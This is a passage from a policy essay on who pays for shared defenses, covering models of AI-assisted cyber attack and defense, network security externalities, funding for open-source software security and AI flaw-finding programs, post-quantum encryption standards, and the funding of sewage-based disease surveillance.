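Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment in AI, s represents the signals available to the defender, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's investment. As the attacker invests more, h rises, and δ falls because the attacker learns to evade the defenses it meets. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

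Suppose q₀ is 20 percent. If the defender alone invests, and δds reaches 3, the chance of a breach falls to about 6 percent. If the attacker then invests too, doubling h and halving δ, the chance rises to about 17 percent. Without the loss in δ, it would have risen only to 11 percent, so roughly half of the attacker's gain in this example comes from weakening defenses the defender has already paid for.

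Bono then defines an arms race ratio, R, as the amount by which one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach, divided by the amount by which one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. When R is below 1, the defender's extra unit has the larger effect. R compares units of AI deployed, not dollars, so it is not the offense-defense balance itself. If a unit costs the defender three times what it costs the attacker, then even at a ratio of 0.5, an extra dollar spent on attack changes the chance of a breach more than an extra dollar spent on defense.

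Most organizations have many attack surfaces, which are the places where someone might get in, such as email accounts, laptops and cloud servers. With N of them, the ratio at the start of the race is

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the initial rate at which AI strengthens attacks and δ₀ is the defender's initial effectiveness. The exponent ρ measures how thinly the defender has to spread its capacity to analyze signals. At ρ = 1, ten surfaces each get a tenth of the analysts' attention. At ρ = 0, each gets as much as a single surface would. Finally, γ is the fraction of what the defender learns on one surface that helps it detect attacks on the others.

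The table below sets α to 1, δ₀s to 2 and ρ to 1. These values are only for illustration.

| Attack surfaces | Nothing shared (γ = 0) | 10% shared | 50% shared | Everything shared (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A defender with one surface starts with an advantage. But with 100 surfaces and no sharing, an extra unit of AI helps the attacker 50 times as much as the defender. With 10 percent sharing, that ratio never goes above 5, however many surfaces the organization adds, and full sharing removes the disadvantage of size.

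These results depend largely on ρ. If ρ were 0, meaning analysis didn't have to be spread thinly, a defender with 100 surfaces and no sharing would have a ratio of 0.5, the same as a defender with one surface. Bono expects ρ to be near 1 where human analysts are the bottleneck and nearer 0 where automated systems do the work. AI that takes over the analysts' job could therefore make sharing matter less than it does in the table.

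The formula doesn't require a public good either, because it describes one organization sharing signals among its own surfaces. That organization keeps the whole benefit, so it has every reason to pay. Bono identifies a public good in sharing between organizations. A company that reports an attack helps everyone detect the next one but receives only a small part of the benefit, so he expects companies to share too little. He also expects them to spend too much on private protection, because some of it diverts attackers to other targets.

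Bono argues for these two conclusions but doesn't derive them. His equations contain only one defender, and he calls the claim about many defenders a conjecture that follows standard reasoning about public goods. That reasoning is sound, but it can't show how large either error is or whether moving a given dollar from private protection to sharing would help.

### Breaches that spread

Nagaraj and Lee do derive a shortfall for many defenders at once. They consider institutions linked in a network, where a breach at one can spread to others along any chain of links. Each institution chooses what fraction of its own initial risk to remove, and the cost rises with the square of that fraction. When each considers only its own losses, institution i removes

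(wλ₀/κ) · Mᵢᵢ

whereas the best choice for all of them together is

(wλ₀/κ) · zᵢ

The loss from a breach is w, the initial risk is λ₀, and κ sets how expensive prevention is. Mᵢᵢ measures how much a breach at institution i raises that institution's own risk, including through infections that travel around the network and come back. It equals 1 if none come back. zᵢ adds up the effect on every institution in the network, including i. The shortfall in defense is proportional to zᵢ − Mᵢᵢ, the risk that institution i poses to all the others.

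Suppose a breach at a software vendor can spread to a payment processor and from there to a bank, with the risk halving at each step. Then z is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 for the vendor, 1.5 for the processor and 1 for the bank. If wλ₀/κ is 0.4, each firm acting alone removes 40 percent of its own risk. Under the best plan, the vendor would remove 70 percent, the processor 60 percent and the bank 40 percent. Only the bank already does enough, because its breaches can't spread to the other firms.

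Nagaraj and Lee also simulate 200 firms, each linked to six others on average. The average firm removes about 13 percent of its risk when it decides for itself, while the best average is about 44 percent. Requiring every firm to meet its best level cuts the expected harm by 39.1 percent, before counting the cost of the extra prevention. They chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so the figure shows that the shortfall can be large but is not an estimate for any real financial system.

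The theorem assumes that breaches spread weakly enough for the total risk to stay finite, and that losses rise in direct proportion to risk. It also treats the initial risk as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a firm that protects itself diverts attackers to its neighbors, which caused the overspending in the example of the two banks. In a network where breaches spread and attackers are also diverted, firms could spend too much or too little on defense.

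The back-door argument depends more on another of the model's assumptions, that a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee infer from this that getting the firms to coordinate would achieve nothing, and that only cutting the links or imposing a minimum level of prevention will close the gap. Other models don't assume that choices are independent. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), for example, describes situations in which firms have less reason to protect themselves as more of the others do so.

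That conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that firms can't pay one another or sign contracts. In the three-firm example, raising the vendor's prevention from 40 to 70 percent would leave the vendor slightly worse off, but the processor and the bank would together gain twice what the vendor loses. The processor alone would gain enough to cover the vendor's loss, so it could pay more for the vendor's software in return for tighter security. Such contracts would be much harder to arrange among 200 firms with thousands of indirect paths between them, so a mandatory minimum level of security looks more attractive there.

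### When do markets supply enough?

Markets should do well where whoever pays for the defense would also suffer the loss, as when a company guards its own trade secrets. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the winner is the side whose effort costs less relative to what it stands to gain. If that is the defender, it spends just enough to make the attacker give up.

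Shared defenses can also attract enough money if a few large firms receive most of the benefit, since those firms can bargain with one another. The same can happen if everyone's security depends on the least protected member and all have about the same amount at stake. Larger groups need what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Medical associations, for example, offer members journals and insurance along with the lobbying that helps all doctors. An association of companies could share its warnings about new attacks only with members that report attacks on themselves.

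Companies can sell security warnings because, unlike the light from a street lamp, a warning can be withheld from people who don't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that excluding people who haven't paid often depends on technology, as when cable allowed broadcasters to charge for television. A security company that monitors thousands of customers can combine their signals and sell the result by subscription. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* notes that such a provider can take into account how one customer's security affects another. Subscriptions leave out those who can't or won't pay, though. That does little damage when the product protects only the buyer, but if breaches spread, customers still face attacks that arrive through firms that don't subscribe.

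The law can create the right incentive where prices don't. Varian calculates that, for a total-effort good, a fine equal to everyone else's losses will produce the best level of effort if it falls on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For a weakest-link good, courts need to set a standard of care and hold any party that falls below it liable. Both rules work only if the responsible party can pay. A company worth $1 billion that risks causing a $100 billion catastrophe can pay for at most 1 percent of the damage, so even a perfectly enforced fine would give it far too little reason to prevent it.

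## Is secure software underfunded?

Open-source code is close to a pure public good, because anyone can copy and use it for free. Step 2 of the back-door argument is that separate actors provide too little shared defense. If that is true, the security of open-source code should suffer.

Keeping software secure takes three kinds of work, and different people pay for each, so one can have plenty of money while another has too little. Researchers invent tools and methods, such as fuzzers and encryption schemes. Programmers use the tools to find and repair flaws in particular programs. Every organization that runs those programs then has to install the repaired version.

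### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. A visitor's computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive almost 64,000 bytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key. Released versions had contained the flaw for two years. The internet survey company Netcraft estimated that it exposed about half a million secure websites.

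Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled OpenSSL's money, wrote that month that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from support contracts, but never as much as $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six. In the week after the disclosure, donors sent about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10.

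Larger sums followed within weeks. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

Free riding explains part of this, but probably not all of it. A safer OpenSSL would almost certainly have been worth more than $100,000 a year to a company the size of Google, so the large users could have paid years earlier and still come out ahead. They seem not to have noticed how few people were working on OpenSSL until it failed.

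### What is open-source code worth?

In *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the gap between what open-source software costs and what it saves its users. They identified widely used packages from audits of the code inside companies' products and scans of websites. For each package they counted the lines of code, converted them into working time with a standard engineering formula, and multiplied by programmers' wages. Writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion.

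The study estimates the value to users as what it would cost if every firm that uses a package had to write its own copy. A package that costs $100,000 to write and is used by 5,000 firms would be worth $500 million. The total came to $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times the cost of writing each package once.

The $8.8 trillion figure is far more than users would pay if open-source code disappeared, because someone would write a replacement for each program and sell it, so thousands of firms wouldn't each have to write their own. Neither figure measures spending on security, and a very valuable program could already be well protected. To show underfunding, one has to show that extra spending would have prevented losses greater than its cost, as it very probably would have for OpenSSL.

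The paper also finds that 5 percent of the developers created 96 percent of the value to users. Paying to secure the most important code would therefore mean supporting a fairly small group of people.

### A public contest to invent automatic repair

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health. Teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on versions of real programs. The organizers planted flaws in the code and newly wrote most of them, so that the AI models could not rely on memorized answers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits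 for AI models.

A working repair earned three to six points, and a demonstration that a flaw existed earned one or two, with faster answers scoring higher. The organizers gave repairs more points because a repair helps a program's developers more than a warning does.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent) in the final. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

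DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models in the final at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw the teams found, planted or real. That is cheap for a serious flaw in important software. DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per task, but a task could be a repair, a demonstration or a judgment on somebody else's bug report, and several teams could complete the same one. Developing the systems cost far more than running them in the final. DARPA (2024) set aside $29.5 million for prizes over the whole competition and required finalists to release their systems for anyone to use.

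So a public agency paid most of the visible cost of a free tool, much as it should under the theory of public goods. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for the final.

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects. DARPA had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, leaving $570,000 unspent.

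### Project Glasswing finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Private companies began to search for software flaws on a much larger scale in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave open-source organizations $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to two security programs through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

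After the first month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, as Anthropic reported in a May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile searching open-source projects itself. The running tally published by Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI models found | 37,966 |
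| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, mostly without review | 3,225 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the possible flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of those that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says that human review limits the whole process, and that the company has confirmed many flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

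*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 repairs, just 15 of them since early September, while the number of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000. The German writer Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck's figure is lower because it counts the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest.

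Progress is slow even by the larger count. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's total for repairs was 421. The total therefore rose by 208 in about eight weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to get through the roughly 4,500 reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived. The pace may improve, since Anthropic sent many of the reports recently and repairs take time. Some reports will also turn out to be mistaken.

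### Who checks the repairs?

Finding software flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Writing repairs is getting easier too. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), says that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman was skeptical at first but came to think some AI-written repairs were "pretty good".

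The scarce resource is the time of people who know a program well. They have to decide whether a report describes a real danger and whether the proposed repair would break something else, and they are responsible for the result. A volunteer who receives a hundred reports, half of them wrong, has to investigate all hundred. DARPA's contest put little weight on saving such people time. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that was wrong in half its submissions lost only about 6 percent of its score.

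Cornelißen recounts that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had "confirmed" and accepted only one, of low severity. By VulnCheck's count, they later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated service, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Severity ratings also cause trouble. Where Garrity could compare the two, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while software maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that high.

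That automated service, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends reports directly to projects that ask for them, without human review. Anthropic says it suits projects that already keep up with their serious reports, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. The service therefore mainly helps projects with enough people to handle the reports find vulnerabilities faster.

In August, Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, including work on repairs, but these credits have the same limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "Credits are not maintainers". AI can shorten the work, but somebody still has to do the checking. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, Anthropic's original $4 million in cash would pay for about 27 years of one engineer's time, or little more than one working day for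 each flaw the company had reported by November.

Flaws are repaired much faster when a company owns the code. Anthropic sells a scanning tool to businesses, which used it to repair over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in severity and difficulty, but it is consistent with how quickly Mozilla's paid staff repaired Firefox.

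Better reports help too. Cornelißen runs a small project that has used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs. People check each flaw and attach evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent, far above Anthropic's 12 percent, though on a tiny scale. The checking takes up much of the time that automation saves, and paying for it moves this work from volunteers to the people sending the reports.

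### Organizations that install repairs late

A security patch protects only those who install it. It can temporarily put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find what was fixed, then attack anyone still running the old version. Faster patching therefore leaves people who are slow to update with more patches to install and less time to install them.

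*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls these slow adopters "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and often do important steps by hand. In a 2025 British government survey cited in the paper, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty percent used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

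A company can reasonably neglect security while skilled hackers are scarce. When a breach happens, customers whose data leaks bear much of the harm, and the company is rarely liable for it.

Suppose a breach would cost a clinic $50,000 and its patients another $450,000, and that $10,000 a year of protection would prevent it. For the clinic and patients together, the protection is worth buying once the yearly chance of a breach passes 2 percent, but the clinic itself gains only when the chance passes 20 percent. If AI raises the chance from 1 percent to 10, the protection becomes well worth its cost overall, but the clinic still has no financial reason to buy it. Above 20 percent, the clinic would pay if it recognized the danger in time.

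Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks more likely by making them cheaper. A gang that hopes to take $5,000 from a small firm won't spend $20,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time on the attack, but it might spend a few hundred dollars on an AI model.

A British government test in December 2026 suggests how far that cost could fall. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by the two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. This network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the one Mythos Preview beat in April. Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's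 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result shows what these models can do against unattended defenses, not what a criminal could do with the public version against a company whose staff respond to alarms. But many trailing-edge organizations don't have such staff. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after the test.

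On November 24, the same agency had described real attacks, which CyberScoop covered in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks used no new methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and the agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

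The two findings are compatible because criminals were mostly not using models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. So most victims so far could have protected themselves with existing measures. How long that remains true depends partly on how soon attackers get stronger models.

Making tools free doesn't ensure that they are adopted either. DARPA has tried to introduce the contest's finalists to operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work with their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. A partnership between another finalist, Trail of Bits, and the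 US health department has gone better and has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

### New encryption, paid for in advance

Encryption shows that invention and adoption can fare very differently. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough one could work out private keys from public ones, which would break most of the public-key encryption in use. Nobody has built one that large, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once someone does, so secrets that must last for decades need protection before then.

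In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide for new encryption and signature schemes that would run on ordinary computers and resist attacks by quantum ones. It received 82 proposals, published the candidates and invited everyone to attack them, which exposed some serious flaws. In 2022, one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, with a weekend's computation on a laptop, and two others broke a scheme called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. In August 2024, NIST published its first three finished standards, which anyone can use for free.

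On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and described no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

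The standards were ready because a public agency had started work ten years earlier, to counter a different threat. If it had waited for commercial demand, organizations would now be looking for a replacement while the candidates still faced years of testing. Private researchers also contributed, and those at IBM helped design several of the winning schemes. The agency's main contribution was to run a neutral contest and settle on common standards. Without that, rival companies might have adopted incompatible schemes or ones with undiscovered weaknesses.

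Each organization still has to pay to find every place where it uses the old encryption, update the software, and replace equipment that can't run the new methods. In 2024, the White House estimated that this would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. An early adopter gains little until its partners also switch, because both ends of a connection must support the new encryption, much as with a weakest-link good.

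Some of the switch to post-quantum encryption has cost users almost nothing. Browser makers built it into their products, and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, added it to its network. By October 2025, Cloudflare reported that the new encryption protected over half of the human-generated traffic it handled against later decryption. Most of the people whose traffic was protected never made a decision about it. Adoption is slower where no large supplier can make the switch for everyone, as with old industrial controllers and payment terminals.

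### What companies pay for anyway

Companies fund a great deal of software defense for their own reasons. They pay outsiders to report flaws, and DARPA says these "bug bounties" range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Palo Alto Networks, a network security company and Glasswing partner, put more than five times the usual number of fixes into a single release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' early access to Mythos.

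AI companies gain as well. Once the credits run out, Glasswing's participants pay for the model, at $25 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its results. Fixing a flaw helps whatever the motive, but commercial motives do influence the form of the help. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for its own product as in cash.

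This spending is strong evidence against a general shortage of money for secure software. Invention now attracts public prizes and large private budgets, although a public body may still have to start early on threats that customers don't yet worry about, as happened with the post-quantum standards. Repair is most clearly underfunded in code that volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use, but that shortfall is small enough to close. Hiring one engineer at $150,000 a year for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November would cost about $102 million a year. That is roughly what Anthropic promised in credits and less than 0.05 percent of the $213 billion projected for cybersecurity spending in 2025.

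The shortfall in adoption is harder to estimate and probably larger, because it is spread across millions of organizations. Some underestimate their own risk and would benefit from spending more. Others, like the clinic, have customers who bear most of the loss. Grants to open-source maintainers would give both groups better software but would not get them to install it.

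## Who pays for disease surveillance and other defenses against pandemics?

Governments pay for most of the monitoring that could reveal a new epidemic. In the United States, this funding has tended to rise in response to emergencies and fall once they pass. Companies have much less reason to buy disease surveillance than to protect their own software, because most of the benefit of surveillance goes to others. Surveillance is therefore stronger evidence than secure software for the claim that separate actors provide too little shared defense (step 2 of the back-door argument). Vaccines, air filters and checks on DNA orders attract different amounts of private money.

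### How sewage reveals an outbreak

Many viruses leave genetic material in the stool of people they infect, often before those people feel ill. A sewage sample from one large treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. Most laboratories test the sample with PCR, a method that copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but the laboratory has to know which stretch to copy, so it will miss a virus that nobody has described and can miss a known virus if someone has altered that stretch.

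Untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software compares the fragments with known pathogens and can also flag an unfamiliar fragment that keeps becoming more common. This could reveal an engineered virus before anyone knew what to test for. But nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless sources. If one fragment in 100 million belongs to the new virus, a laboratory that reads 10 million fragments will probably see none of it, while one that reads a billion can expect to see about ten. Reading a billion fragments costs far more than a PCR test.

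Both methods miss people with septic tanks and people whose treatment plant nobody samples. They also miss diseases that leave little trace in sewage, and neither shows who is infected.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), describes how older surveillance systems did badly when Covid-19 arrived. Hospitals report the symptoms of emergency patients, but the first Covid patients came during flu season and seemed to have flu. Diagnostic laboratories mostly confirm known diseases. BioWatch, a federal program begun in 2003, runs about 600 air samplers in more than 30 places and tests for specific agents that a terrorist might release. It takes 12 to 36 hours to produce a result and played no part in detecting Covid. Sewage testing did better, with studies finding the virus four to seven days before the corresponding surge in cases.

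### What is a week of warning worth?

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially. If they double every 3 days, they double four times in 12 days, so a response that starts 12 days sooner begins with one sixteenth as many infections (1/2⁴), or 1,000 people instead of 16,000. The gain is smaller if infections grow more slowly.

| Warning comes earlier by | Infections left to deal with, if they double every 3 days | If they double every 6 days |
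|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 40% | 63% |
| 7 days | 20% | 45% |
| 12 days | 6% | 25% |

More sensitive monitoring also gives earlier warning. Suppose a laboratory reads eight times as many fragments and can therefore detect a virus when an eighth as many people carry it. It would detect the virus three doublings sooner, or nine days at the faster rate. Gaining another nine days would take another eightfold increase, so each extra day of warning costs more than the last.

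The warning has no value if nobody acts on it. Officials also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, since an unfamiliar fragment may be harmless.

Even so, the case for spending more looks strong. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output. If such a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $160 billion a year. A national sewage-monitoring program costing $120 million would pay for itself if it cut that loss by even a tenth of 1 percent.

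### A warning is hard to sell

A warning about a new virus is useful mainly because it lets people isolate the first patients and start work on tests and vaccines, which protects everyone, including people who didn't pay for the warning. A company that detects outbreaks could share its warnings only with subscribers, as security companies do with news of cyberattacks, but the virus would then keep spreading and eventually reach its subscribers too.

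Cities face a similar problem. Suppose a city with 1 percent of a country's population could spend $1 million a year on monitoring that would save the country $20 million. If the savings were spread evenly, the city would get back $200,000.

Countries may even lose by giving a warning, because others respond with travel bans and canceled orders. International rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, but nobody enforces them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call China's delay in reporting Covid a predictable result. A national authority can't make other countries take part, as it can with its own cities, but it can help them detect outbreaks. US military support for laboratories abroad helped identify the first Covid case outside China, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about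 defense.

### Funding that follows emergencies

After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, funding for state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million to $200 million in two years, then fell to about $70 million by 2008. According to the War on the Rocks article that gives these figures, laboratories can't always use the money well when funding is high, because they struggle to keep staff and equipment when budgets change so much.

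Sewage monitoring followed a similar course. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to connect local treatment plants (Washington Examiner, *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, 2026). The federal government spent about $500 million on it between 2021 and 2024. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give two figures for its coverage, 42 and 47 percent of the population. At either figure, the system cost less than $1 a year for each person covered. Expanding it will cost more per person because the large city plants joined first. Most of its tests still target only known pathogens.

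All of that money came from one-time emergency funds. The system was due to run short in late 2025, but Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that a spending law signed on February 3 seemed to have averted the shortfall. However, NEHA, an association of environmental health professionals, warned that the CDC had used up its emergency money and would have nothing for the national program after September 30. In June, The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) quoted a policy director at the American Society for Microbiology, who described "a patchwork of funding" with no dedicated budget line. The society had coordinated a letter asking Congress for at least $120 million for 2027, or about 35 cents per American.

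Other parts of public health also lost money. In 2025, the federal FoodNet program, which tracks foodborne diseases, cut its monitoring from eight pathogens to two, according to *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program* (Carter, 2026). By May 2026, the administration had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to a Legis1 summary. It also proposed $5.485 billion for the CDC's core public health programs in 2027. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts that funding at roughly $6.5 to $8 billion a year between 2011 and 2021, not adjusted for inflation. The proposal would move some programs to other agencies, so the difference isn't all a cut.

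A president's proposal doesn't bind Congress, which rejected deep health cuts in 2025 and looked certain to do so again, as Faust (2026) explains in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*. Public alarm may also bring money back. By December 1, days after the United States lost its measles elimination status, lawmakers from both parties were backing a bill to strengthen sewage monitoring, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026). If passed, the bill would be the third funding increase to follow an outbreak or attack.

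### A trust fund for early warning

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that yearly budgets don't suit a system that has to run continuously. Legislators get more credit for visible emergency spending than for routine work, and companies won't build laboratories for a customer that may stop buying next year. They propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with money that Congress would not have to renew annually. Agencies could sign contracts for five to ten years, cities and states that met federal standards would receive matching grants, and an outbreak that passed a set threshold would automatically trigger extra funding.

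Under this plan, the government would set requirements, fund the system and supervise the companies that competed to build and run it. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, already does most of its technical work through contractors. Every sewage site would have to adopt untargeted sequencing within five years. The report also proposes strict privacy rules, such as removing human genetic material from the data, because cities will refuse to take part if residents think the government is watching them.

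A protected budget also protects programs that don't work. BioWatch has run for over two decades although its tests may miss new or altered agents, and a trust fund could have made it even harder to end. The report's requirements for coverage and speed would help only if agencies dropped contractors who fell short.

More money alone wouldn't connect the existing systems either. The Institute for Progress' *Mapping America's Biosurveillance* (2026) finds monitoring spread across many federal bodies, including the Postal Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, with gaps and duplication. The Department of Homeland Security has had a center for combining their data since 2007. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge its coordination ineffective, though several federal agencies told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that the center's products were particularly helpful early in the Covid pandemic.

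### Public money and company credits for AI

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Of the announced "up to £300mn", only £100 million is government funding, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The rest is in-kind support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models through a program called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

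Credits are useful for analyzing sequences or designing drugs, and they save money for a laboratory that would otherwise have to buy access to the models. But the laboratory can't use them to pay anyone to collect sewage, run a sequencing machine or test a vaccine on volunteers. Credits may also cost the companies less than their stated value, since each company sets the price of its own product. Still, the government is paying a third of the stated total in cash, which the lab can spend on whatever is scarce. Cash made up a much smaller share of Anthropic's original offer for software security.

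The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a much smaller effort in September, a contest for software that can find known and unknown threats in untargeted sequencing data. Entrants submit a proposal, build a prototype and then go through a blind test, according to Camden's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). Their software must explain its findings and give a confidence level. DHS picked eight finalists in November and gave each up to $10,000, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million "Ready, Set… ID the Biothreat"* (2026). The winner will get up to $450,000.

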